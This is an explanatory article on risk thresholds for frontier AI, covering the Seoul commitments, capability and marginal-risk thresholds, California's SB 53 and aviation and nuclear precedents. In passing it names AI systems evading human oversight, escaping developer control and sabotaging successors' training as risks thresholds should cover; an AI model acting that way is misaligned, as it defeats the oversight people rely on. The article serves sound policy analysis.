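# Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI: Setting a Limit and Showing That a Model Stays Below It

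## What a risk threshold is

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be over a given period. A regulator or company sets the limit first, then assesses whether a product's risk stays below it. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such limits since at least the 1980s. Governments, researchers and AI companies are now trying to apply the idea to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

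Frontier AI could cause large harms, such as a terrorist group building a biological weapon with a model's help, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or an AI system slipping out of human control. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that much of this risk could stem from a small number of company decisions, such as whether to start a big training run or release a model. Anyone who makes such a decision accepts some level of risk, even if nobody has written it down. In their example, a company might accept a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. When they wrote in June 2024, no company appeared to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept.

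### The Seoul commitments

A month earlier, on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments had announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had promised to set risk thresholds. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it adequately reduced them. It would also explain how it had chosen the thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. Each company would include all of this in a safety framework, a published policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a threshold.

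The commitments are voluntary and apply the limit to residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. A company may continue developing or deploying a model only if the company itself judges that the residual risk would stay below its thresholds. If no safeguards can keep the risk that low, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.

They also let a company choose how to define a threshold. It may use the model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, provided that it is possible to assess whether the model has crossed the threshold. A company could therefore keep its promise without stating a probability, and companies have mostly done so in the frameworks that a later section examines.

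The next day, 27 nations and the European Union made a parallel promise to develop shared risk thresholds (UK Government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*). They singled out models that could meaningfully help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight. Two years later, the companies' thresholds still differed widely. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, describe them as ad hoc, thinly justified and hard for outsiders to compare. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly criticizes wording such as "meaningful uplift", meaning substantial help to someone who wants to build a weapon, because it identifies a real concern but gives an enforcer no quantity to check.

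### Risk, tolerance and threshold

Risk, in this field, means the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Benefits are not part of it. They come in when someone decides how much risk to accept, and that amount is the risk tolerance of a company, a regulator or a society. A risk threshold makes the tolerance precise. In its simplest form it is an inequality:

P(harm of severity S or worse within period T) ≤ p

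An American aviation rule of 1988, which Koessler and colleagues cite, has this form. The harm S is a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, the period T is one flight-hour, and the probability p is one in a billion. The number p means little without S and T. An aircraft that flew continuously for a year at exactly that failure rate would have about one chance in 114,000 of such a failure, so a limit of one in a billion per year would be nearly nine thousand times stricter.

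A single pair of S and p that limits accidents killing a thousand people or more sets no separate limit on accidents that kill fifty. Regulators who set limits on deaths therefore tend to use several pairs, which together form a curve, with lower permitted probabilities for larger accidents. Another option is to limit expected harm, the average of the possible harms weighted by their probabilities. Anterola and colleagues do this for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Expected harm is a single number that people can compare across risks, but it hides how the harm is distributed. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths and the certainty of ten deaths both come to ten expected deaths. A society may well regard the first as worse, and it can use the inequality above to act on that view.

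Thresholds can also be verbal, such as "only proceed if the risk is low". But Koessler and colleagues found that regulators very rarely use verbal thresholds, which leave the assessor to decide what "low" means.

A risk threshold is one kind of risk acceptance criterion, which is any rule for judging whether a risk is acceptable. Other criteria require a company to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, to use the best available technology, or to obtain the consent of the people at risk. A company that installs the best available safeguards satisfies the technology rule even if those safeguards are poor and the risk stays high, but a risk threshold would still prevent it from going ahead.

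Writers do not agree on the vocabulary. Some use "risk tolerance", "risk limit" and "risk threshold" interchangeably, and some reserve "risk appetite" for the risks a business runs with its own money. In 2023 OpenAI used "risk thresholds" for limits defined by what a model can do. Under the definitions here, those are capability thresholds.

### Thresholds on compute, capability and risk

AI policy uses three quantities to decide when a model needs more care: the computation used to train it, its capabilities, and the risk it poses. Koessler and colleagues treat training compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Each quantity is closer than the last to what people care about, but harder to measure.

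Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The developer can count it, and can forecast it before training starts. It can indicate danger because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, but Koessler and colleagues consider this link too loose to decide whether a model is safe to release. They recommend using compute thresholds as a first filter, to select models for closer scrutiny and early precautions such as better security. The EU's AI Act works in roughly this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations may pose "systemic risk", and requires its provider to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

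Training compute is now only loosely linked to a model's capabilities. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The old US threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed them. Experts already doubted compute as a measure of danger in autumn 2024, when Schuett, Choi and colleagues put 98 statements to 166 of them for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). The statement that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable scored 1.20 on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Using compute to identify systems for further scrutiny scored 0.68, with respondents from private companies slightly against it (−0.17) and the rest in favour (0.79).

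A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop an activity. Developers check whether a model has reached it by running model evaluations, which test what the model can do in a field such as biology or hacking. Capability is a better proxy for harm than compute is, because many useful abilities can also be used to cause harm. For example, a model that helps chemists find medicines may also help someone find toxins. But models with the same abilities can carry quite different risks, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are, how well society has prepared, and who has access to the model. Anterola and colleagues account for access in their estimates with a multiplier, which is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's own service, lower for restricted access, and possibly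 higher for a model whose files anyone can download and alter.

Experts define "capability threshold" somewhat differently. Schuett and colleagues defined it for their respondents as a level of capability together with adequate safeguards, but noted that others mean the capability level alone and treat safeguards as the response to reaching it. Schuett and colleagues used "red line" for a capability that would be unacceptable regardless of safeguards.

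A risk threshold limits harm directly rather than through a proxy. It also lets a company hold cyberattacks and biological attacks to the same limit in expected deaths or dollars, whereas capability thresholds set by intuition may allow far more risk in one field than in another. But risk is hard to estimate because there are few past incidents to count, the worst outcomes are rare, and researchers understand poorly why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds are the ideal test in theory but that nobody can yet rely on them in practice. For now, they recommend using capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards.

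### Estimate, compare, add safeguards, estimate again

In ordinary risk management, the company estimates the risk and compares the estimate with the limit. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates the risk again. It goes ahead once the estimate falls below the limit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator allows a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 per year that a model leads to an attack with a thousand or more deaths. The developer estimates the probability for the model without safeguards at 5 in 10,000. Risk managers call this the inherent risk, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains. The developer then adds filters that refuse dangerous requests and monitoring that catches users who keep trying. If these safeguards prevent nine attacks in ten, the remaining risk, called the residual risk,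 is 0.5 in 10,000, which is below the limit. If they prevent only half, the residual risk is 2.5 in 10,000, and the developer must find better safeguards or withhold the model.

The conclusion in this example depends almost entirely on two estimates, the 5 in 10,000 and the nine in ten. A developer can't look up either one, and a modest error in the second would reverse the conclusion. If the filters stopped only seven attacks in ten, the residual risk would be 1.5 in 10,000. Much of the work of showing that a model stays within a limit is defending estimates like these.

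Checking a model against risk thresholds continues after release, because users find new ways to apply the model and developers update it. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed wanted companies to run these checks before deployment (1.46), at regular intervals (1.41) and with every new version (1.30).

### Direct and indirect use

A company can use a risk threshold directly, as in the example above, by estimating a particular model's risk and comparing it with the limit before release. Other industries usually use risk thresholds this way.

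The indirect use comes before the model exists. A company or regulator takes the limit on harm and works backwards to the level of ability at which a model would exceed it. This requires a risk model, a map of the steps from a model's abilities to a harm, with a probability or quantity at each step. With the invented limit of 1 in 10,000, the developer would ask how much help with biology a model could give before the yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack passed that figure. The answer becomes the capability threshold, and the developer can use the same exercise to identify which safeguards would bring the risk back down. From then on, the developer tests for the ability and does not need a new estimate of deaths for every release. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use general safety goals to decide whether power plants need new requirements.

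Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds (the indirect use), because tests of ability are far less uncertain than estimates of harm. They would keep the direct comparison as an additional check, in case a capability threshold is misplaced or goes out of date. The surveyed experts ranked the two uses the other way round, giving 1.22 to the statement that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions and only 0.56 to using them to set capability thresholds. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since "inform" is a weak requirement. Company respondents also gave little support to tying capability thresholds to a level of unacceptable risk (−0.08, against 0.70 for everyone else), and such a rule would constrain their own thresholds.

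In either use, fixing a threshold in advance prevents a company from finding out how risky its model is and then deciding that this much risk is fine. But risk estimates are uncertain enough that the company can still arrive at a convenient figure. For this reason, and because even honest estimates are so rough, Koessler and colleagues would not yet base a decision on a risk threshold alone. If a model exceeds the threshold, the company might instead have to run further tests with outside evaluators, or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release. Survey respondents also supported closer scrutiny of a system that exceeds a risk threshold (1.49, among the highest scores of all 98 statements) more strongly than a strict rule against deploying it (0.00).

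## Defining the harm, the period and the baseline

Before anyone can choose or check the probability in a risk threshold, they must decide which harms count, how severe those harms must be, and what period and territory the threshold covers. They must also decide how closely a harm must be connected to the model, and whether the threshold applies to one model, one developer or the whole industry. Two thresholds of 1 in 10,000 can allow very different amounts of risk if these choices differ.

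### The harm and the severity line

California's law on frontier AI, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

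The wording leaves out several cases. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed a hundred people one at a time, the deaths would not count, because there would be no single incident. A billion-dollar cyberattack in which hackers closely directed the model would fall outside the clause on cyberattacks. According to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for legislators, a fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The law also excludes any model trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer, however dangerous it is.

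The 50-person threshold is a political choice. An earlier version of the bill, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also analyzed, set it at more than 100. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) notes that Britain's national risk register reserves "catastrophic" for events with more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

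Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the same term much more loosely. It gives catastrophic risk its "plain meaning", which covers the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company handles SB 53's definition in separate documents. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people could meet California's definition, but would probably not be a catastrophe in Anthropic's sense. Loose wording lets a company consider harms that legislators didn't think to list. But two assessors who estimate the probability of "fundamental destabilization" may have different events in mind, so their figures can't be compared. Anthropic is more specific about new biological and chemical weapons, where it means events at least as bad as COVID-19.

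Neither document contains a complete risk threshold. SB 53 sets the severity of the harm, but its definition expresses the likelihood only in words, as "foreseeable and material", and gives no period. The law requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but lets them choose the levels.

### The causal link to the model

Many people and tools contribute to an attack, so a limit needs a rule for when a harm counts against a particular model. SB 53 requires that the model "materially contribute" to the harm. New York's RAISE Act, in the version then before the legislature, required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes that standard as narrower than SB 53's.

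Meta's 2025 safety framework used an even narrower test. A model reached the "critical" threshold only if the harmful scenario would not occur without that particular model (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*). This test misses cases where any one of several models would have been enough. If a terrorist group could have built its weapon with either of two models, neither was essential, so neither reaches the threshold.

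Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could argue that its own precautions would not have prevented the cancer, but some courts would still hold every company liable. A limit based on material contribution similarly counts the attack against both models. Adding up the models' risks then counts that attack twice, which overstates the total but is safer than not counting it at all.

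### Period and territory

A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so over ten years. Few commercial models stay in service that long. But a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, so the risk lasts as long as people keep using copies. The period of risk can also begin before release. SB 53 covers a model's development and storage as well as its use and deployment, so it applies to a model that escapes its developer's control during internal testing.

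Some harms occur long after the act that causes them. One of Anthropic's capability thresholds concerns AI systems that could irreversibly raise the probability of a later global catastrophe through sabotage, for instance by manipulating how their successors are trained. The sabotage might kill nobody in the year it happens, so a limit on deaths per year would not capture it unless the assessor counted the higher probability of catastrophe as a harm.

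The territory a limit covers matters most when a single country sets the limit. If attacks are equally likely to strike anywhere people live, a country with 1% of the world's population bears about 1% of the risk. A regulator there that allows a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack on its own territory therefore tolerates about a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an attack somewhere in the world. A pandemic would spread across borders, so national and worldwide limits are closer together for biological weapons.

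### One model or all of them

American rules on rocket launches show how the scope of a limit changes its meaning. The rules limit the expected number of casualties among the public. An older version of the Code of Federal Regulations set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic releases and blast waves. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these with one limit. The revised text, which the website LegalFix reproduces, allows 1 in 10,000 for all three hazards together.

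The total risk the FAA permits rose by only about a ninth, from 90 in a million (three limits of 30 in a million, one for each hazard) to 100 in a million (a single limit of 1 in 10,000). Comparing just one of the old limits with the new one makes the increase look more than threefold. The change mattered more for launches with one dominant hazard. A launch with a risk of 80 in a million from debris and almost none from the other hazards would have broken the old rule but satisfies the new one.

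Both versions apply to each launch, and neither caps the total for a year. A hundred launches at the current limit would add up to 0.01 expected casualties, and a thousand launches to 0.1. The same thing happens when a regulator sets a limit for each AI model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 models are in use and each has exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

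1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰ ≈ 20/10,000 = 1/500

A society that wanted to keep the total at 1 in 10,000 would have to hold each model to 1 in 200,000. If 20 more models came onto the market, each model's share would fall to 1 in 400,000, even though the existing models had not changed.

The models' risks may also overlap. If the same few terrorists would use whichever model was available, 20 similar models might be hardly more dangerous than one, and the total could stay near 1 in 10,000. An equal division would then be far too strict. But a developer that studies only its own model will miss attacks that combine several models, and these could push the true total above the sum of the separate estimates.

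A regulator could divide the total among developers instead. With five developers, each would get a limit of 1 in 50,000, and a developer with ten models would have to keep their average risk to 1 in 500,000. A limit per developer removes the incentive to split one risky product into several. *CENTRY* (2026) applies the same idea inside a single AI system, with a "risk budget" that limits how much risk each component may contribute.

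Dividing the total risk among developers requires knowing the total. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) found that organizations graded risk so differently that it was hard to judge the overall risk or how much each developer added to it.

### Marginal risk and the rival baselines

Terrorists and hackers carried out attacks before AI models existed, so the total risk of an attack includes a part that no AI developer caused. Marginal risk is the increase that a model causes over a stated baseline. Koessler and colleagues think a threshold should usually refer to marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

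*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains how to estimate marginal risk. Analysts break an attack into steps and estimate each quantity for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert review. They then repeat the estimates for a world with language models, and the difference is the marginal risk. Loss of control has no such baseline because an AI system cannot escape in a world without AI, so all of that risk is new.

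Even for cyberattacks and weapons, the answer depends on the baseline. Suppose attackers always choose the most helpful tool they can get, and that with a new model the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack would be 27 in 100,000. The table compares this invented figure with four possible baselines.

| Baseline | Yearly chance at the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
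| No modern AI | 20 in 100,000 | 7 in 100,000 |
| Existing non-AI tools, such as today's internet search | 21 in 100,000 | 6 in 100,000 |
| The developer's last model | 24 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| A competitor's model with weak safeguards | 27 in 100,000 | 0 |

With a limit of 5 in 100,000, the same model fails against either of the first two baselines and passes against the others, so a developer that doesn't name its baseline hasn't fully stated its limit. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about the baseline. They distinguish a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available.

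California's SB 53 uses a version of the pre-AI baseline. The law excludes the risk from information that a model outputs if people could find it in substantially similar form elsewhere, such as in a textbook. The other source can't be a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model), so a developer can't point to a competitor's chatbot.

### The case for marginal risk

Marginal risk is attractive mainly because it measures what the developer's decision changes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that releasing an open-weight model adds little danger if it only lets people do what they can already do cheaply with other tools. Withholding such a model would protect almost nobody and deny its benefits to everyone else.

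Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to observe their frequency, but researchers can compare how well people do a task with and without a model. Williams and colleagues criticize how companies use marginal risk, but accept that it is sensible in general for both reasons.

The argument for including competitors' models in the baseline is that they limit what one company can achieve alone. If a rival has released an equally capable model without safeguards, attackers can use that one, and strict safeguards elsewhere may be burdensome and prevent little harm. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a baseline fixed in 2023 could put careful developers at a disadvantage and would leave out changes in the world unrelated to AI.

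But a rival's weak safeguards would make a developer's own unnecessary only if attackers knew about the rival's model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions hold. The last is unlikely because different models have different strengths. For accidents, such as harmful health advice, a second unsafe model exposes more people and so harms more of them. And if each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%.

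The developer also needs to know what the rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work. Companies find this hard to establish even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections while still unsure whether the model had reached the threshold that required them.

### How a moving baseline hides rising risk

Alaga and Chen's central objection to a post-AI baseline is that each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose a regulator allows each new model to add at most 2 in 100,000 to the yearly risk, measured against the models already available, and each new model adds 1 in 100,000. Every model passes, but after 20 releases the yearly risk has risen by 20 in 100,000, or 1 in 5,000. With a fixed baseline, the third release would have exceeded the limit.

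The growth is faster still if the rule lets each release raise the existing risk by a percentage. At 10% per release, 20 releases can multiply the risk by 6.7. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this exponential growth and objects in particular to judging an open-weight model against the developer's previous open-weight release. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members use marginal risk, calls the gradual version of the problem "risk creep".

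Competition can make the increase sudden. If every company measures itself against the least careful one, one company that drops its safeguards gives all the others a reason to follow. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies might even count in their baseline models they only expect their rivals to build, so that each behaves recklessly because it predicts that the others will.

A developer's marginal risk appears smaller when the other developers are more dangerous. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that marginal risk should excuse very little, because with only three to ten frontier developers each one's share must be between a third and a tenth of the total. A commenter gave a counterexample in which three developers are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The total risk is then 99.2%, and without one of the developers it would still be 96%, so that developer's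 marginal risk is only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. If the other two were safe, its marginal risk would be the full 80 points. However, the counterexample also supports the companies' claim that one of them acting alone can do little.

### Fixed baselines and caps on the total

The simplest solution is to fix the baseline at a date. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, for example, compares its models with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The measurement then includes the total effect of many small increases. But researchers must estimate what attackers could do with the tools of an increasingly distant year, and a careful company may be bound by a standard that its rivals ignore.

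European transport regulators use a baseline that can move only towards greater safety. Under a principle known by its French acronym, GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. An AI developer could make a similar promise, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests a commitment to safeguards as strict as those currently in use across the industry. This would stop companies from weakening their safeguards because others had, but the total risk could still rise as the number of models grew, and one company that made no such promise could lower the standard for the rest.

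Developers can also report both absolute and marginal risk. Anthropic no longer commits on its own to an absolute limit, because the total risk also depends on its rivals, but it still promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. If it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead while the industry's total risk is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. These rules make a rising total risk harder to overlook, but they don't set a level at which the company must stop.

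A cap on the total would supply that figure. A regulator could still judge each new model by its marginal risk, and refuse any that would take the total over the cap. This would require a common method of estimation, information from every developer, and a rule for dividing the total between companies with models already in use and new entrants. It would also require a plan for what to do if a new estimate shows that the total is already too high. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A developer could strengthen the safeguards on models that run on its own computers, or withdraw them. It can do neither for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the risk from those copies would continue to count toward the cap.

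## Risk limits in nuclear power, aviation and other industries

People who propose risk limits for AI usually start from the limits that aviation and nuclear regulators use. Those regulators based their limits on quite different sources, and none accepts a number alone as proof of safety.

### Where the numbers came from

Under American law, a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single fault. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on this rule, equates the phrase with a probability of about one in a billion per flight-hour. A failure is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limit is higher for less severe failures, at one in 10 million per flight-hour for those that could kill or seriously injure a few people and one in 100,000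 for those that could cause distress and perhaps injuries.

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight-hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They reasoned that such faults should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours on the new aircraft. Checking that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

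10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour

The limit therefore combines the accident rate at the time with two rough guesses. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed under this approach have proved acceptably safe in service. The FAA also stresses that the figure is not a goal for the accident rate. An aircraft with 100 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, would have a total risk of one in 10 million per hour.

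Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) states its risk limits per year. According to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft issued for consultation in July, a nuclear site should not expose anyone to a risk of death from a radiation accident above 1 in 10,000 a year. Below 1 in a million a year, inspectors should stop asking for improvements. ONR based these figures on an older British framework for industrial risk in general, whose creators used data from actual industries. Under that framework, a risk of up to 1 in 1,000 a year is tolerable for workers.

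The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead compares nuclear risk with the other risks people face. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces its two numerical objectives from the first proposals to the final policy of 1986. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Both limits therefore become stricter as those other risks fall. If other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, for example, the first objective allows 5 in 10 million, and if they kill half as many, it allows half as much risk.

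### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the chance that a particular person dies. Societal risk concerns how many people die, and especially how many die at once. If a plant exposes each of its neighbours to a 1 in a million yearly risk of death, the individual risk is the same whether it has a thousand neighbours or a million. But the expected number of deaths is a thousand times higher with a million neighbours, and individual risk doesn't show whether people would die one at a time or together.

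Individual and societal risk are easy to confuse. The NRC originally presented its cancer objective as a limit on societal risk, but in 1985 its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out that the objective limited individual risk, because it didn't depend on how many people the plant affected.

The distinction matters a great deal for AI because an engineered pandemic could threaten everyone. A limit of 1 in a million per person per year would permit about 8,000 expected deaths a year among eight billion people.

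ONR therefore has a separate limit for accidents that eventually kill 100 or more people, on or off the site. A yearly chance above 1 in 100,000 is unacceptable, and inspectors do not pursue the risk further if the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

### Reading a graph of frequency against deaths

To limit accidents of every size, risk analysts plot the number of deaths, N, along the bottom of a graph and the yearly frequency of accidents that kill *N or more* people up the side. Both scales are usually logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten. The regulator draws a limit line that slopes down to the right, and the plant's curve must stay below it everywhere.

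Suppose a plant could have three kinds of accident, with the invented frequencies below. The limit line passes through ONR's upper figure for 100 deaths, and the maximum allowed frequency falls by a factor of ten each time the number of deaths rises by a factor of ten. All frequencies are per million years.

| Deaths (N) | Accidents killing exactly N | Accidents killing N or more | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
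| 10 | 50 | 56 | 100 |
| 100 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The plant meets the limit at 10 and 100 deaths but exceeds it at 1,000, so its owner has to reduce the risk of the largest accident even though the smaller ones are much more frequent.

The slope of the line reflects how bad a large accident is considered to be compared with several smaller ones. In this example, society treats one accident with 1,000 deaths like ten accidents with 100 deaths each. A regulator that considers the single large accident worse would draw a steeper line, perhaps requiring accidents ten times as deadly to be a hundred times as rare. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee proposed a milder adjustment that gave slightly more weight to early deaths in large accidents.

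Accepted limits for accidents with 1,000 or more deaths range from about 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Differences in slope can explain part of this. Extending ONR's two figures for 100 deaths along the gentler and the steeper slope gives limits at 1,000 deaths that range from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion. Proposals for a single industry can differ as much. In 1981 the American reactor company General Atomic offered two alternative lines for societal risk. At a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, one allowed 100 deaths from cancer and the other 0.1. Anyone who applies a nuclear limit to AI therefore has to specify which limit they are using.

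### The two-limit system

British regulators use two limits because they want operators to keep reducing risk even after it has become tolerable. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and one below the lower limit is broadly acceptable. If a risk falls between the two, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and may stop only when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

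The Ministry of Defence's *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation* (2021), a procedure for military equipment, suggests valuing the prevention of one death at about £1 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would therefore reject a safety measure that costs £2 million and would prevent one death on average. Under ALARP, the project must adopt the measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and the ministry does not set a ratio for this. A project can't refuse a measure just because its budget is too small. If it has done everything practicable and the risk still exceeds the upper limit, the risk remains unacceptable unless there are exceptional reasons to go ahead.

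Under a single risk threshold, an AI developer whose estimate came out just below the limit could ignore a cheap safeguard that would halve the remaining risk, whereas the two-limit system would require the developer to install it.

The upper limit is not absolute, however. ONR may let an old plant keep running above it if the operator has no practicable way to reduce the risk soon and has a plan to reduce it later. The Ministry of Defence warns projects against changing the criteria after failing to meet them.

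Critics of the British system argue that it leads operators to spend heavily on reducing very small risks. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) blamed an "overly conservative, process-driven culture" and called on the government to define tolerable risk for the whole country. Many of the people the Taskforce consulted had trouble interpreting "reasonably practicable". The British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* also argues that excessive paperwork is itself dangerous, because workers become expert at passing audits and lose touch with the physical plant.

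The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026. It plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and asked an expert panel to report on tolerable risk by June, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. In late July, ONR was still waiting for the panel's findings. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September. In *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), lawyers at 39 Essex Chambers also question how much the reforms might weaken regulatory independence.

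ONR has already responded to part of the criticism. It used to call the lower limit a "basic safety objective", which sounds like something to aim for. In the consultation document for its new principles, ONR (2026) renames it a "regulatory focus level" and explains that it is not a target for operators. But inspectors may reduce their scrutiny only if the operator's estimate of the risk is credible. The complaint about wasted effort is strongest for plants that can show their risk is tiny, and no frontier AI developer can yet produce an estimate of that quality.

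### How operators show that they meet the limits

An aircraft maker lists the ways each system could fail and classifies them by their effects. When a complex system could fail catastrophically, engineers often draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the catastrophic failure and works down to the combinations of component faults that could cause it. They then estimate the probabilities of these faults from data on how often the components fail.

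For example, suppose an aircraft crashes only if two hydraulic systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 flight-hours. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing both is

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

which is ten times better than the limit. But if contaminated fluid disables both systems once in 100 million hours, the true risk is about ten times worse than the limit. Engineers therefore look specifically for shared causes, such as a fire, a maintenance error or a design mistake that affects both systems.

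Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours before it carries passengers, so the claim depends on this kind of analysis, together with tests and the service record of similar equipment. The FAA reviews the evidence before it certifies the design. It does not accept a calculated probability below one in a billion as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen. If the maker later modifies the aircraft, it must check whether the original assessment still holds.

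A British nuclear operator must produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the plant is safe, as a condition of its licence. For complex plants, the argument includes a probabilistic safety analysis, in which analysts trace possible faults to the radiation doses and deaths they could cause. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for a new reactor design, for example, compares the results of this analysis with the regulator's numerical targets. The operator must update the safety case as the plant ages and incidents reveal new information. The regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), also tells inspectors not to accept a period of unusually high risk just because the yearly average looks low.

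### Whether the comparison holds for AI

Representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries met AI companies and officials at the AI Action Summit in 2025 to discuss thresholds. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, some participants warned that limits of this kind would be hard to set for frontier AI because the systems are new, keep changing, have many uses and have caused few recorded incidents. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

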